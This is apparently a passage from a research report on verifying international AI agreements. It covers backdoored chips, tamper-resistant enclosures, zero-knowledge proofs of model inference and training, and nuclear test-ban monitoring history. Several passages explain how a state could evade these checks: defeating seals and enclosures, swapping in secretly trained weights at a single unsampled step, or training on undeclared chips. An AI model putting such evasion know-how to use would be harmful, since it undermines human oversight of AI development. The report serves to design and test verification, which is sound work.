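A FlexHEG requires trust in a simpler chip instead of a very complicated one. But the maker of the simpler chip could still hide a flaw in it that leaks the prover's secrets or signs false statements on command.

Nvidia has already faced this suspicion. In August 2025 it said that its products had no backdoors and that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Taipei Times, 2025). The denial may well be true, but a foreign buyer can't confirm it, because a Blackwell chip has 208 billion transistors and a malicious change might involve very few of them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that checking location by signal delay doesn't require a backdoor. Nvidia still worries that such checks will make foreign customers trust it less, and the Chinese government also opposes them.

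Baker and colleagues want open, heavily vetted designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper protection. Experts from both countries could search the designs for flaws, and chipmakers would build them into their leading products. A published design doesn't show that the factory followed it, so inspectors would also pick finished chips at random, scan their layout and compare it with the design. Baker and colleagues list reliable comparison as another open research problem. A scan could also miss sabotage that changes only the trace chemicals in the silicon.

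Random scanning also protects the verifier better than the prover. A prover that wants to hide a large training run must tamper with many chips, so a few hundred scans would probably include one of them. But a verifier may be able to steal a model by tampering with only a few chips. If it sabotages ten in a batch of 100,000, 300 scans have a 3 per cent chance of including one.

The remaining answer is redundancy, in which each side could supply its own secure processor and a certificate would count only if both processors had signed it. A hidden flaw in one processor would then not be enough to forge a certificate. The flawed processor could still leak secrets or block a valid certificate, so outgoing traffic from both would need to be restricted and checked. Baker and colleagues extend the same principle to the whole system, with network taps, power sensors and whistleblowers as separate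 sources of evidence in case the chips have been compromised.

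## Tamper-resistant enclosures against state attackers

Anyone who can open a secure processor can copy its key, rewire it or replace it, so a FlexHEG is no more trustworthy than the case around it. The same applies to network taps, power sensors and any other device that inspectors leave in the prover's building. Companies have sold tamper-resistant cases for decades, largely to banks worried about thieves and dishonest employees, but under an AI agreement the attacker would be the government of the country hosting the data centre.

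Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a state cheating in secret might use hundreds of specialists, and a state openly breaking an agreement might use thousands. The prover controls the building's power, cooling and temperature. It can work on an enclosure for months between inspections, and can practise on copies until it finds a method that leaves no trace. It may also have helped to design or manufacture the enclosure, in which case Petrie and Aarne warn that it could have steered the design towards a weakness known only to its own experts, such as one that a particular kind of laser can exploit.

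### Showing entry and responding to it

A tamper-resistant case is hard to open. A tamper-evident one shows that someone has opened it, which is useful only if someone inspects it. A tamper-responding one also erases its keys or disables the device. Entrust's *Physical Security*, part of the manual for a small commercial security module, illustrates how the first two differ. Hard resin covers the module's electronics, and a seal closes the outer case. The resin would show damage too, but nobody can see it behind the sealed case, so Entrust counts only the seal as evidence.

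Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for verification, because a state that wants to stay in an agreement can't risk inspectors finding many opened cases. Tamper evidence is not enough if the agreement relies on the enclosed device to restrict what a chip does in future. A state that has decided to leave the agreement doesn't mind being caught, so the enclosure has to disable the chip before anyone can remove the restriction.

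*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a two-stage response to tampering. The device first wipes its secrets, including the key it uses to sign statements. It can then optionally disable the AI chip permanently by blowing many microscopic fuses. Designers have to build these fuses into the chip, so an enclosure for existing chips would need another method, such as a voltage surge. A battery keeps the sensors running if the operator cuts the power.

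False alarms become expensive if the response destroys the chip. If each chip has its own enclosure, and each enclosure gives a false alarm once in a thousand years, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose 100 chips a year, worth about $3 million at the 2025 price of an H100. That is affordable, but the prover would also worry that the verifier had found a way to set off all the enclosures at once, a kind of sabotage that Petrie and Aarne list among the threats. A tamper-evident case doesn't create this risk, which makes it easier for both sides to accept.

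### How an enclosure detects entry

Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to detect an intruder, and recommend combining them so that no single failure defeats the whole enclosure.

| Component | How it reveals entry | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Conductive mesh | A fine conductor winds through the walls, and a circuit measures its resistance or capacitance. Cutting it changes the reading. | The circuit needs constant power |
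| Radio sensing | Radio waves fill the case, and any object that enters changes how they reflect. | Tests of one prototype used only metal probes |
| Sensors for temperature, voltage, radiation and lasers | They detect attempts to disturb or scan the electronics from outside. | Each sensor covers only the attacks its designers expected |
| Physically unclonable function | The device derives its key from random features of the enclosure, so damage destroys the key. | Deriving the key can take seconds |
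| Seal | An inspector checks it for damage or compares its unique pattern with an earlier photograph. | It reveals nothing until the inspector arrives |

A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a device's secret key from the physical properties of its enclosure. Tiny manufacturing differences in thickness and spacing give each enclosure's mesh slightly different electrical properties. When the device starts, a circuit measures these properties and converts them into the key, which the device needs to sign statements or decrypt its data. The key does not exist while the device is off, so an attacker who scans the device's memory then won't find it, and the device needs no battery. If someone drills through the mesh, the measurements change and the device can no longer produce its key.

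The measurements also change slightly with heat and age, so the circuit has to tolerate small differences, and a very small hole might fall within that tolerance. Some attacks on a running chip call for a response within milliseconds, which is too fast for a PUF without other sensors. The key has to pass through ordinary circuits whenever the device uses it, and a fine probe might read it there. Designers can make this harder by placing those circuits where an attacker would have to destroy the mesh before reaching them.

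Losing the key stops a device from signing statements, but the AI chip can keep computing unless it needs the key for something essential. Designers could create that need by encrypting the chip's firmware with the key, but Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker would then need only one unencrypted copy of the firmware to restart every disabled chip, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

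### Why an AI server is harder to enclose than a bank's security module

A bank's security module is a small computer that guards cryptographic keys, such as those that protect card payments. One such module, the IBM 4758, had a tamper-responding case and was on sale by 1998, according to the blog Unmitigated Risk. It was a card that fitted into a type of PC slot that supplied at most 25 watts. Nvidia's B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, so an enclosure around a rack of 72 such chips would have to let out up to about 86 kilowatts of heat.

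Fans need openings in the enclosure, and an attacker can put tools through them. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal-coated foam, which lets air through but leaves no straight path inside. Radio sensors would detect any change in the foam's shape. With liquid cooling, the coolant could stay inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. An enclosure that fits between the chip and its cooler would avoid the problem, but it would have to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well.

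The enclosure also needs openings for cables. A tray from one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks holds four AI chips and has links to the other trays, optical cables to the rest of the data centre, a separate maintenance connection, and lines for power and coolant. A bank's module needs far fewer connections.

The need for repairs may be the hardest problem. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B used 16,000 H100s and stopped 466 times in 54 days, and Meta traced 78 per cent of the unexpected stops to hardware. If every stop came from a separate fault, a tray of four chips would have a fault about every 15 months, and a rack of 72 would have 14 a year. Many faults need only a restart, so there would be fewer repairs than faults. But if even one stop in ten required someone to open a case, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have about five legitimate openings a day. Each would give a cheat an excuse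 to get inside the enclosure, so an inspector would have to watch the repair and reseal the case.

The alternative is to keep the case sealed permanently and include spare chips that take over when others fail. Petrie and Aarne say this would be easier in Nvidia's racks, where every chip connects to central switches, than in Google's systems, where chips connect to their neighbours in a grid and one failure disrupts the routes around it.

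Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip. At the extreme, the enclosure could be the whole data centre. But a larger enclosure has more surface to defend and more parts that can fail, and each successful entry gives an attacker access to more chips.

### What tests have shown

The main American standard for security modules, FIPS 140-3, has four levels. Level 2 requires tamper evidence, and level 3 also requires the module to respond when someone opens a cover. At level 4, the module must detect entry from any direction and erase its keys immediately, and it must withstand abnormal temperatures and voltages as well as deliberate attempts to cause faults. An accredited laboratory checks the module against these requirements, but passing does not show that the module would resist a team with a state's budget, a year to work and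 plenty of copies of the module.

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the top rating, made by IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them. One is a complete server, which HashiCorp, a business partner of Private Machines, describes on its page *Private Machines* as the first cloud server certified to level 4 under the previous version of the standard. A device as large as a server can therefore be certified, although this one does not have to cool a tray of AI chips.

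In 2001, researchers at the University of Cambridge extracted a key from an older IBM module, the 4758, by exploiting a flaw in its software. They never breached the case, which may have been good but did not protect the key from a mistake elsewhere in the design.

Secrecy may also partly explain the newer modules' clean record. Petrie and Aarne note that neither company publishes much about its defences. An AI agreement would remove that protection, because each government would insist on examining the design before trusting the device. No public evidence shows how well a level 4 enclosure resists a state that has the full design.

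Seals have a worse record. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, led by Roger Johnston, studied more than 90 types of seal and defeated all of them with quick, cheap methods. The team also found that simple changes, such as training inspectors to look for the most likely attacks, often made a seal much harder to defeat. These results suggest that use by nuclear inspectors is not enough reason to trust a seal. Petrie and Aarne still think seals could help, because defeating thousands without making a mistake is much harder than defeating one.

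There is very little public evidence on tamper-resistant enclosures for AI servers. TamperSec, a start-up, is developing enclosures for AI hardware using sensor layers, networks of conductive tracks and shielding. It says its product prevents changes as small as a few nanometres to a chip. Its job advertisements mention tests under heat and electrical interference, but no results from attacks on the enclosure appear to be public.

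In the talk *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, Mehmet (2025) proposes physically destroying a chip in response to tampering, because an attacker with unlimited time might still recover secrets from a chip that has only erased its memory. Of eight trials with small explosive charges on an older type of Nvidia chip, four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The trials did not include a sensor to detect an intruder or anyone trying to prevent the explosion. Mehmet calls the method ready for immediate use, but the results depended heavily on the setup, and a data centre would need permits to keep explosives.

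Chipmakers are starting to build some of this protection into the chip itself. AMD has announced processors with a second layer of silicon, containing sensors, that covers the back of the chip. The processor won't start if someone damages or removes that layer. Samples are due in the second half of 2027 and production in the first half of 2028 (Sugue, 2026, *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*). The fastest of these processors has less than a fifth of an H100's top speed, so they would be more useful as the secure processor beside an AI chip than as a replacement for it. AMD sells compatible versions without the protective layer, so a FlexHEG team could begin its design now. No one has yet published an attack test of the protective layer or the sensors.

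### Whether an enclosure can hold against a state

Scher and Thiergart's two-year estimate for a FlexHEG implies that a usable enclosure could be ready in that time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods into a tamper-evident enclosure for AI chips would take 2 to 10 person-years and give usable results within one to three years. Cankaya thinks full assurance against a highly capable opponent is unlikely in the near future, "if ever", because the designers can't know everything the opponent can do.

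Cankaya would therefore have cameras, sensors or guards watch the equipment for as long as it is in use. They would record who enters the building and which devices each person touches, and inspectors would examine a random sample of the equipment. Seals and PUFs would add extra protection.

These positions are closer than they first appear. Petrie and Aarne accept that states "can likely compromise the best current secure enclosures", and their estimate covers only a minimal tamper-evident design, which could include cameras. They would leave an enclosure that can stop an openly hostile state to a separate project, perhaps by governments with access to classified research. Cankaya lists a cheap, mass-produced tamper-evident enclosure as an open research problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also lists tamper-proof server enclosures as an unsolved problem, and *Hardware-Enabled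 Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as another.

Whether an enclosure could ever replace people on site remains in dispute. This matters most if a government refuses to admit permanent guards, because the enclosure would then have to resist tampering on its own between visits. The public evidence doesn't support relying on an enclosure alone. If guards and cameras are there anyway, a much weaker enclosure would still be worth having.

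A funded attack by a national laboratory could settle much of the uncertainty about whether these enclosures can resist a state. The attackers would receive the full design, dozens of copies and at least a year to practise. They would then open and reseal some enclosures from a larger batch, and inspectors from another laboratory would try to identify which ones. The test would measure the share of opened enclosures that the inspectors found, and the time, cost and equipment that each entry required. Petrie and Aarne say that the cost per device is currently difficult to estimate. If the inspectors did no better than chance, developers could stop treating an apparently intact enclosure as evidence that nobody had opened it. A tamper-responding design would need a further test of whether it erased its keys before the attackers reached them.

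*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that companies, intelligence agencies or a public contest could provide the attackers. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, call for a publicly backed research programme that could pay for such work. A contest would be the cheapest option, but its entrants would probably lack a state's equipment. A national laboratory would have that equipment, but its government might keep a successful attack secret for later use. The United States and China would each have to run their own tests, and neither could be sure the other had reported everything it found. A successful attack would therefore be much more informative than a failed one.

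### What an enclosure adds if it only delays entry

Delaying an attacker is useful when the site is monitored. Suppose a specialist team needs eight hours to open an enclosure, alter the device and reseal the case. The team could do this to one enclosure in a night, but 1,000 enclosures would take 11 months of work around the clock. Ten teams could finish in about a month, but they would have to bring their equipment past the cameras or take the servers elsewhere. For a case built into the chip itself, that equipment might include a focused ion beam machine, which cuts and rewires circuits at microscopic scale.

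Even a poor chance of detecting each entry adds up. Suppose that inspectors examine a tenth of the enclosures and recognise only one in twenty of the opened ones they examine. The chance of catching any particular opened enclosure is then 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5 per cent. If the state opens *m* enclosures, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.995^*m*:

| Enclosures opened | Chance that inspectors find at least one |
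|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 16 | 8% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

If each enclosure held one chip, a state that needed 200 chips for hidden training would have to open 200 enclosures and would probably be caught. If each held a rack of 72 chips, the state would have to open only three, and the chance of detection would fall to 1.5 per cent. Small enclosures are therefore much better at deterring hidden training, though large ones are easier to build. The calculation assumes that attackers sometimes leave a trace that inspectors can recognise. If the attackers have a method that leaves no trace, inspectors will not detect the tampering, however many enclosures the state opens.

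An enclosure that only delays entry is least useful for protecting secrets, because a thief may need to open only one enclosure to steal a model's weights. The verifier would have to assume that a determined state could obtain a few keys, so it would have to avoid designs in which one stolen key compromises other devices.

Inspectors could find more traces of tampering by taking enclosures apart in a laboratory. Cankaya proposes this for the optical parts of the monitoring system, which would be easy to swap so that inspectors could remove them at very short notice. The same approach could work for enclosures if the prover could first wipe the chips inside. At the 2025 price of an H100, destroying 300 single-chip enclosures would cost about $9 million in chips, compared with about $3 billion for all the chips in a 100,000-chip data centre.

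## Cryptographic proofs of training and inference

The auditing environment and the sealed secure processor both handle the prover's secrets, so both governments have to guard them. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this. The prover would do the work on its own machines and attach a mathematical proof that the result is correct. The verifier would check the proof on its own machines without seeing the model, so neither side would need to trust the other's chips.

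### Proving one matrix multiplication

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose the prover multiplies an input *A* by secret weights *B* and reports the result *C*. *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and *C* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Each number in *C* combines a row of *A* with a column of *B*. The 50, for example, is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8.

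The prover first commits to all three matrices. Only then does the verifier pick random multipliers, say 2 and 5 for the rows and 3 and 1 for the columns. Multiplying each number in *C* by its row's and its column's multiplier, and adding everything up, gives

2 × 3 × 19 + 2 × 1 × 22 + 5 × 3 × 43 + 5 × 1 × 50 = 1,053.

*A* and *B* must give the same total. The row multipliers reduce *A* to (17, 24), the column multipliers reduce *B* to (21, 29), and 17 × 21 + 24 × 29 is also 1,053. If the prover had reported 51 instead of 50, the first total would have been 1,058. A false *C* passes only if its errors happen to cancel, and the prover can't arrange that because it committed before it knew the multipliers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses random numbers with about 2¹²⁴ possible values and gives the chance that a false proof passes as about one in 10³¹.

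So far the verifier would still have to see the matrices. With 4,096 rows and columns, the second total is a sum of 4,096 products. A procedure called sumcheck reduces this sum to a single product in 12 rounds. In each round, the prover sends a short summary of the sum, the verifier replies with a random number, and the prover uses that number to merge the terms in pairs. The verifier then needs only one number derived from each matrix, and a special kind of commitment lets the prover show that these numbers are correct without revealing the matrices.

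Even these few numbers reveal a little about the weights, so a zero-knowledge system hides the numbers with random masks, which Sable does not use. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal an entire model, so a prover that supplied 3,000 a day would reveal all its weights within a week.

Some steps in a model, such as turning scores into probabilities, are not multiplications. For these, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table. It then links each layer's output to the next layer's input. The verifier then knows that weights matching the commitment turn this prompt into this answer. It learns nothing else about the weights, but it usually must know the model's architecture (the number, size and arrangement of its layers), because the architecture determines the equations it checks.

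### Results from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, ZKML took about an hour to prove one run of GPT-2, a model with 81 million weights, according to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. The same year, Sun, Li and Zhang published zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove one run of a 2,048-token text through a model with 13 billion weights. In 2025, Qu, Sun and colleagues cut the proving time for GPT-2 to about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor in *zkGPT*, according to Solberg.

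Two systems from November 2026, FlashProve and Sable, handle much larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds when it proves requests in batches. Most of the FlashProve figures below come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

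| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one chip | 110 tokens a second | 44 tokens a second |
| Computing, compared with ordinary inference | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB | 111 to 500 MB |
| Time to check on a CPU | About 20 seconds | 19 to 56 seconds |
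| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Part of the answer covered by default | One token | All of it |

Sable's overhead looks lower partly because Solberg compared it with a serving program that reads prompts 2.7 times more slowly than a standard 8-bit one.

Proofs of training are far behind proofs of inference. Kaizen, a 2024 system, took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, a small image model, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). A later system, VeriLoRA, proved one step of fine-tuning a language model with 13 billion weights in about 250 seconds, but it covers only a method that trains a small set of added weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list no system that proves the pre-training of a language model, the first stage, in which it learns from large amounts of text.

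### The cost of 3,000 proofs

Inspectors who choose records at random don't need a proof of every record. If 3,000 randomly chosen records all pass, inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that at most 0.1 per cent of the records are false. Researchers long judged proofs impractical because proving a computation costs so much more than doing it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a training run would multiply its cost about 500,000 times.

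At zkLLM's speed, those checks would cost

3,000 × 803 seconds = 2.4 million seconds, or about 670 chip-hours.

Twenty-eight A100s could do that in a day. Proving all 17 billion daily requests in Cankaya's example at the same speed would take about 158 million A100s. The compute needed for sampling depends on how sure the verifier wants to be, and hardly at all on how much work the prover does.

A frontier model needs more than 670 chip-hours, because the models in Cankaya's example use 100 billion weights per token and the texts are 6,000 tokens long. If chip-hours rise in proportion, the total is about 15,000, equivalent to 630 chips working for a day, or 0.3 per cent of the 200,000 chips in the example. The true figure would be higher, because the work for attention, the step that relates tokens to one another, grows with the square of the text's length. Attention made up about half of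 the work in Sable's longest proof, which already filled three quarters of the chip's memory.

Newer systems need less computing. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method, reports that one FlashProve proof takes 58.8 seconds on an H100, so 3,000 would take 49 chip-hours. Even at 94 times the computing of ordinary inference, 3,000 proofs would use only as much as 282,000 ordinary requests, or 0.002 per cent of a day's traffic. If that ratio holds for longer texts and larger models, the amount of computing required is no longer a good reason to reject proofs of inference.

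The sum also omits work that only an inspection would require. FlashProve and Sable are designed for customers, who already know the prompt and the answer. Foreign inspectors shouldn't see the prompt or the answer, so the proof would have to hide both and show that they match the hashes from the network tap. To shrink Sable's proofs, Solberg has built a way to prove hashes at 2.8 microseconds per block of data, but has not yet measured its full overhead. To show compliance with a ban on certain uses, the prover would also have to prove the result of running a screening program on the text.

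### Rounding

AI chips round their results, but proof systems need exact whole numbers. FlashProve and Sable therefore replace the model with a whole-number version, which the company must serve to its customers. Otherwise, rounding differences could prevent an honest company from proving its own answer.

The replacement somewhat reduces quality and speed. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B gave the same most likely token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. On two newer models, scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. With 32 requests at once, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B generated text at 79 per cent of the speed of a standard 8-bit version. A company might accept these losses for a few products, but an agreement that relied on such proofs would impose them on every model it covered.

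*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) leaves the model unchanged. Its proof checks randomly chosen pieces of each computation and allows each piece a small rounding error. With the default 315 samples, however, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation takes 2,073 samples and makes the proof 6.6 times as much work. A test on a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds with fewer than 315 samples. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also proves only part of the computation, by selecting some layers of a pass. It was tested on a whole-number model with 70 billion weights, but only in a single run.

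Song also points out that if rounding sometimes prevents an honest provider from producing a proof, the pattern of failures can leak information about the hidden values inside the model.

### Hiding the architecture

In the system by Liang and colleagues, the company and the auditor agree on a public architecture before the proof begins. Many companies would refuse because their architecture is a trade secret. Song's design hides some of the architecture, and Song leaves hiding the rest to later work.

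Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way around this, but they have not built it. The prover would write a private description of the model and commit to it, then prove that a general checking program known to both sides had read the description and found the computation consistent with it. The verifier would see only the description's hash.

### Proving a training run

A training step adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight, and an update that makes the adjustments. A frontier training run repeats this a huge number of times across thousands of chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would again use sampling. The company hashes selected intermediate results at every step, and an auditor later chooses which steps the company must re-run and prove. To re-run them, the company has to keep old weights, which take up 81 terabytes for 100 steps of a model the size of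 Llama 3.1 405B.

The scheme would add an estimated 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training, mostly to make training exactly repeatable, and a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. Both figures are projections for a design with 13 open problems. One is that when a model's layers are split between chips, the existing settings for repeatable training reduce bandwidth by 64 to 89 per cent. The design also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, so it would miss much of what frontier developers do now.

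Sampling is also weaker for training than for inference, because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, whereas inference requests are mostly independent. A prover could declare a small, legal run and, at one step, swap in weights from a much larger secret run. Only that step would be false, and checking 3,000 random steps out of a million would have a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. A low-compute proof that the weights changed only slightly at every step might solve this, because the prover would then have to spread the swap over many false steps.

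In Liang and colleagues' method, the company commits to its finished model, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the company proves the model's score without proving how it was trained. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights processing 512 tokens. The method helps with task 1B, checking whether a declared model has the required properties, but does not show how much computing the training used. The company also sees the questions, so the method cannot be used for tests that contain dangerous knowledge.

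### Why proofs need physical monitoring

No proof can show that a state has declared all of its computing work. A state could run approved models on a tenth of its chips, supply a valid proof for every request the inspectors choose, and train a banned model on the other chips. A proof also cannot establish where data came from. It can show that a company trained on the files it committed to, but it would still be valid if the company had labelled a rival model's answers as licensed books.

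A proof does not show which machine did the work. Song says FlashProve-Next proves that the provider holds a valid record of the computation, but not which chip performed it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a company could therefore commit to a consistent record of training that never happened on the declared cluster.

The proposed remedy is to put network taps between the machines and make the prover show that the declared training produced the traffic. The proposal would allow network cards that sign their own reports at first, but it calls for taps that belong to the auditor when the prover is a state. Inspectors would still have to confirm that no cable bypasses the taps, count the chips and search for undeclared sites. Proofs could therefore remove the need for a room where inspectors open the records, but not for the guards, cameras and taps that make the records worth checking.

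### Backup plan or main line of research

Cankaya gives proofs this limited role, calling them a "tentative plan B" that would replace the auditing environment if they mature and become the better choice. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want proofs to be a main line of research and argue that a working method must exist before negotiations begin. They compare 36 months for their approach with six to ten years for special-purpose chips, but both figures are their own estimates.

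Anthropic takes a position between these, saying that proofs could contribute to a "toolkit" for checking rules on the pace of AI development. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) lists proofs, along with measures against undeclared computing, among the checks that could support a pause on training while approved models keep running. But Lui warns against putting most technical and political effort into that kind of agreement, because checking training, though harder, would allow some training to continue.

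The results of November 2026 strengthen the case for proofs of inference, which now work in the laboratory on chips that data centres already have. Each government could also write its own software to check the proofs, which makes them easier for rivals to accept than a shared chip. Ansari placed proofs among the least mature tools in April, but that rating concerned proofs of training, for which it still holds.

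It is less certain how well these proof systems resist attack. In Solberg's tests, the system rejected every forgery tried, but Solberg designed both the system and the tests. Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's main guarantees in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. According to Pogorelec, there is no guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. A state would look for an error in the code, and a single one could let it prove false statements until someone else noticed.

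## How nuclear test monitoring was built before the treaties that used it

Researchers are developing most of these techniques for agreements that do not exist yet. Seismologists once did the same for a ban on nuclear tests. The United States began funding their research on a large scale in 1959, and the United Nations adopted a complete ban in 1996. The ban is still not in force, but a worldwide network already monitors for violations.

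### The Geneva experts and Project Vela

By the late 1950s, governments could detect nuclear tests in the atmosphere fairly well. The United States discovered the first Soviet test in 1949 from routine air samples over the Pacific, according to the National Academies. Underground tests were much harder to detect. In September 1957 the United States exploded a 1.7-kiloton bomb, code-named Rainier, under the Nevada desert, and no radioactive material escaped. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of chemical explosive.)

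The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had detected Rainier only up to 400 kilometres away, according to *The GSE Story* (2025) by Rodolfo Console, an Italian seismologist who later worked on the test ban. After scientists objected, the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording from Alaska. But Console writes that the recording contained many other signals of similar size within 24 hours, so Rainier would have been hard to pick out.

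In July 1958, experts from eight countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Geneva to discuss how to verify a test ban. They considered a network of 180 "control posts", which they expected to identify 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion but few of those as strong as a one-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to investigate the unidentified events above five kilotons, which the Soviet side expected to number about 20 a year and the American side about 100. No government built the network. Judging by later networks, Console says it could have monitored events down to about magnitude 3 instead of 4, which means ground movements a tenth as large.

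New American test data soon made the Geneva estimates look too optimistic. In 1959 a US panel led by Lloyd Berkner proposed a large seismology research programme, and on 2 September the Defense Department started Project Vela. It had three parts: Vela Uniform to detect underground explosions, Vela Hotel to detect explosions in space from satellites, and Vela Sierra to detect high-altitude explosions with ground instruments. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funds risky military research, ran the programme.

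*NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* (Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna) puts spending on Vela Uniform at about $450 million by 1970. The National Academies' *Research Support History* gives $202 million for seismology over the same period, so the two probably count different things. From 1970 to 1987 ARPA budgeted another $262 million for seismic research, not adjusted for inflation. The annual budget fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, and was still falling while the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated a complete test ban from 1976 to 1979.

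Vela also paid for the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network. Its first station opened in 1961, and it had 75 by 1964, according to *Seismograph diplomacy*. Sources put its peak at between 115 and 125 stations. The United States gave the instruments to host countries and presented the network as basic science, without disclosing its full surveillance purpose. The Eastern bloc, China and France did not join.

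In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests because scientists could not yet verify a ban on them well enough, according to Ringdal and colleagues. Soviet objections to on-site inspections also made it hard to resolve doubtful cases. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow testing. The United States exploded a bomb of nearly five megatons underground in 1971, and the Soviet Union exploded one of four megatons in 1973.

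### Telling a small explosion from an earthquake

An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the first movement is a push in some directions and a pull in others. Seismologists can therefore tell an explosion from an earthquake by comparing records from stations on different sides of the source, if the signal is strong. Explosions also tend to produce weaker surface waves than earthquakes whose first waves are equally strong. A source many kilometres deep is almost certainly an earthquake, because nobody can place a bomb that deep.

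All three clues fade as the event gets smaller. The first movement disappears in the constant background noise, and the surface waves become too faint to measure. *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network* explains that this is why engineers designed the standard instruments to record faint surface waves. Small earthquakes are also far more common than large ones, so a lower threshold leaves many more events to identify. A state could make its test look smaller by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock.

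Seismologists could detect weaker signals by connecting many seismometers into an array. A wave reaches each instrument at a slightly different time, so a computer shifts the recordings to line up the wave and then adds them. With *n* instruments, the signal grows *n* times but unrelated noise grows only √*n* times, so the signal stands out √*n* times more clearly. The United States paid for an array in Norway, completed in 1970, with 132 short-period seismometers spread across 110 kilometres. Its theoretical gain was about 11.5, but the real gain was smaller because the wave changes somewhat over that distance.

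In 1976 ARPA decided to cut the Norwegian array from 22 groups of instruments to a handful. NORSAR, which operated the array, persuaded ARPA to keep seven and used the spare capacity for an experiment, in which six seismometers within about two kilometres of one another located earthquakes and explosions up to 3,000 kilometres away. This small array measured the direction the waves came from, and calculated the distance from the delay between the fast and slow waves, which grows the farther they travel. Its locations differed from those given by the whole Nordic network by a median of 30 kilometres, and the network's own locations were uncertain by 10 to 30 kilometres or more. A larger version opened in 1985 and became the model for stations in other countries.

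Estimates of the smallest test that seismologists could reliably catch fell over these decades, though the studies did not all measure the same thing. In 1958, the Geneva experts put it at about five kilotons. In 1969, a study published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found that stations could detect tests of one to ten kilotons in most regions but would have difficulty below one kiloton. In the 1980s, *Seismic methods for verifying nuclear test bans* concluded that there was a high probability of identifying tests of about one kiloton, even if a state took elaborate measures to hide them.

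Others still thought that was not good enough. *Seismic verification of underground explosions* called a verifiable complete ban "a contradiction in terms", because no technology could rule out very small tests. The dispute was also about how small a hidden test had to be before it stopped mattering, which better instruments could not settle. AI agreements raise the same question about how much hidden computing matters.

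After the Cold War, researchers compared the Norwegian recordings with American and Soviet lists of tests. The array "had them all", according to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo.

### Twenty years of preparation by the Group of Scientific Experts

Besides good instruments, rival governments needed a monitoring system they could run together. Experts had met occasionally in Geneva since 1958, but after a 1973 meeting, the Swedish researchers Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman concluded that occasional meetings would never produce such a system. They wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate from governments. Sweden proposed such a group, and in July 1976 the UN-linked disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both sides of the Cold War.

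The group published a design in March 1978. More than 50 stations would send a brief summary of every signal they detected, giving its time, strength and frequency, and international data centres would combine these reports. If an event looked suspicious, any government could ask for the full recordings. Ringdal and colleagues say this design became the basis of today's system. An AI monitoring system based on hashes and random checks similarly collects a little information about everything and full records for a few cases. Unlike those AI records, seismic recordings contained few secrets.

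The group then ran three large tests, mostly using natural earthquakes:

| Test | Dates | What countries exchanged | Where analysts combined it |
|---|---|---|---|
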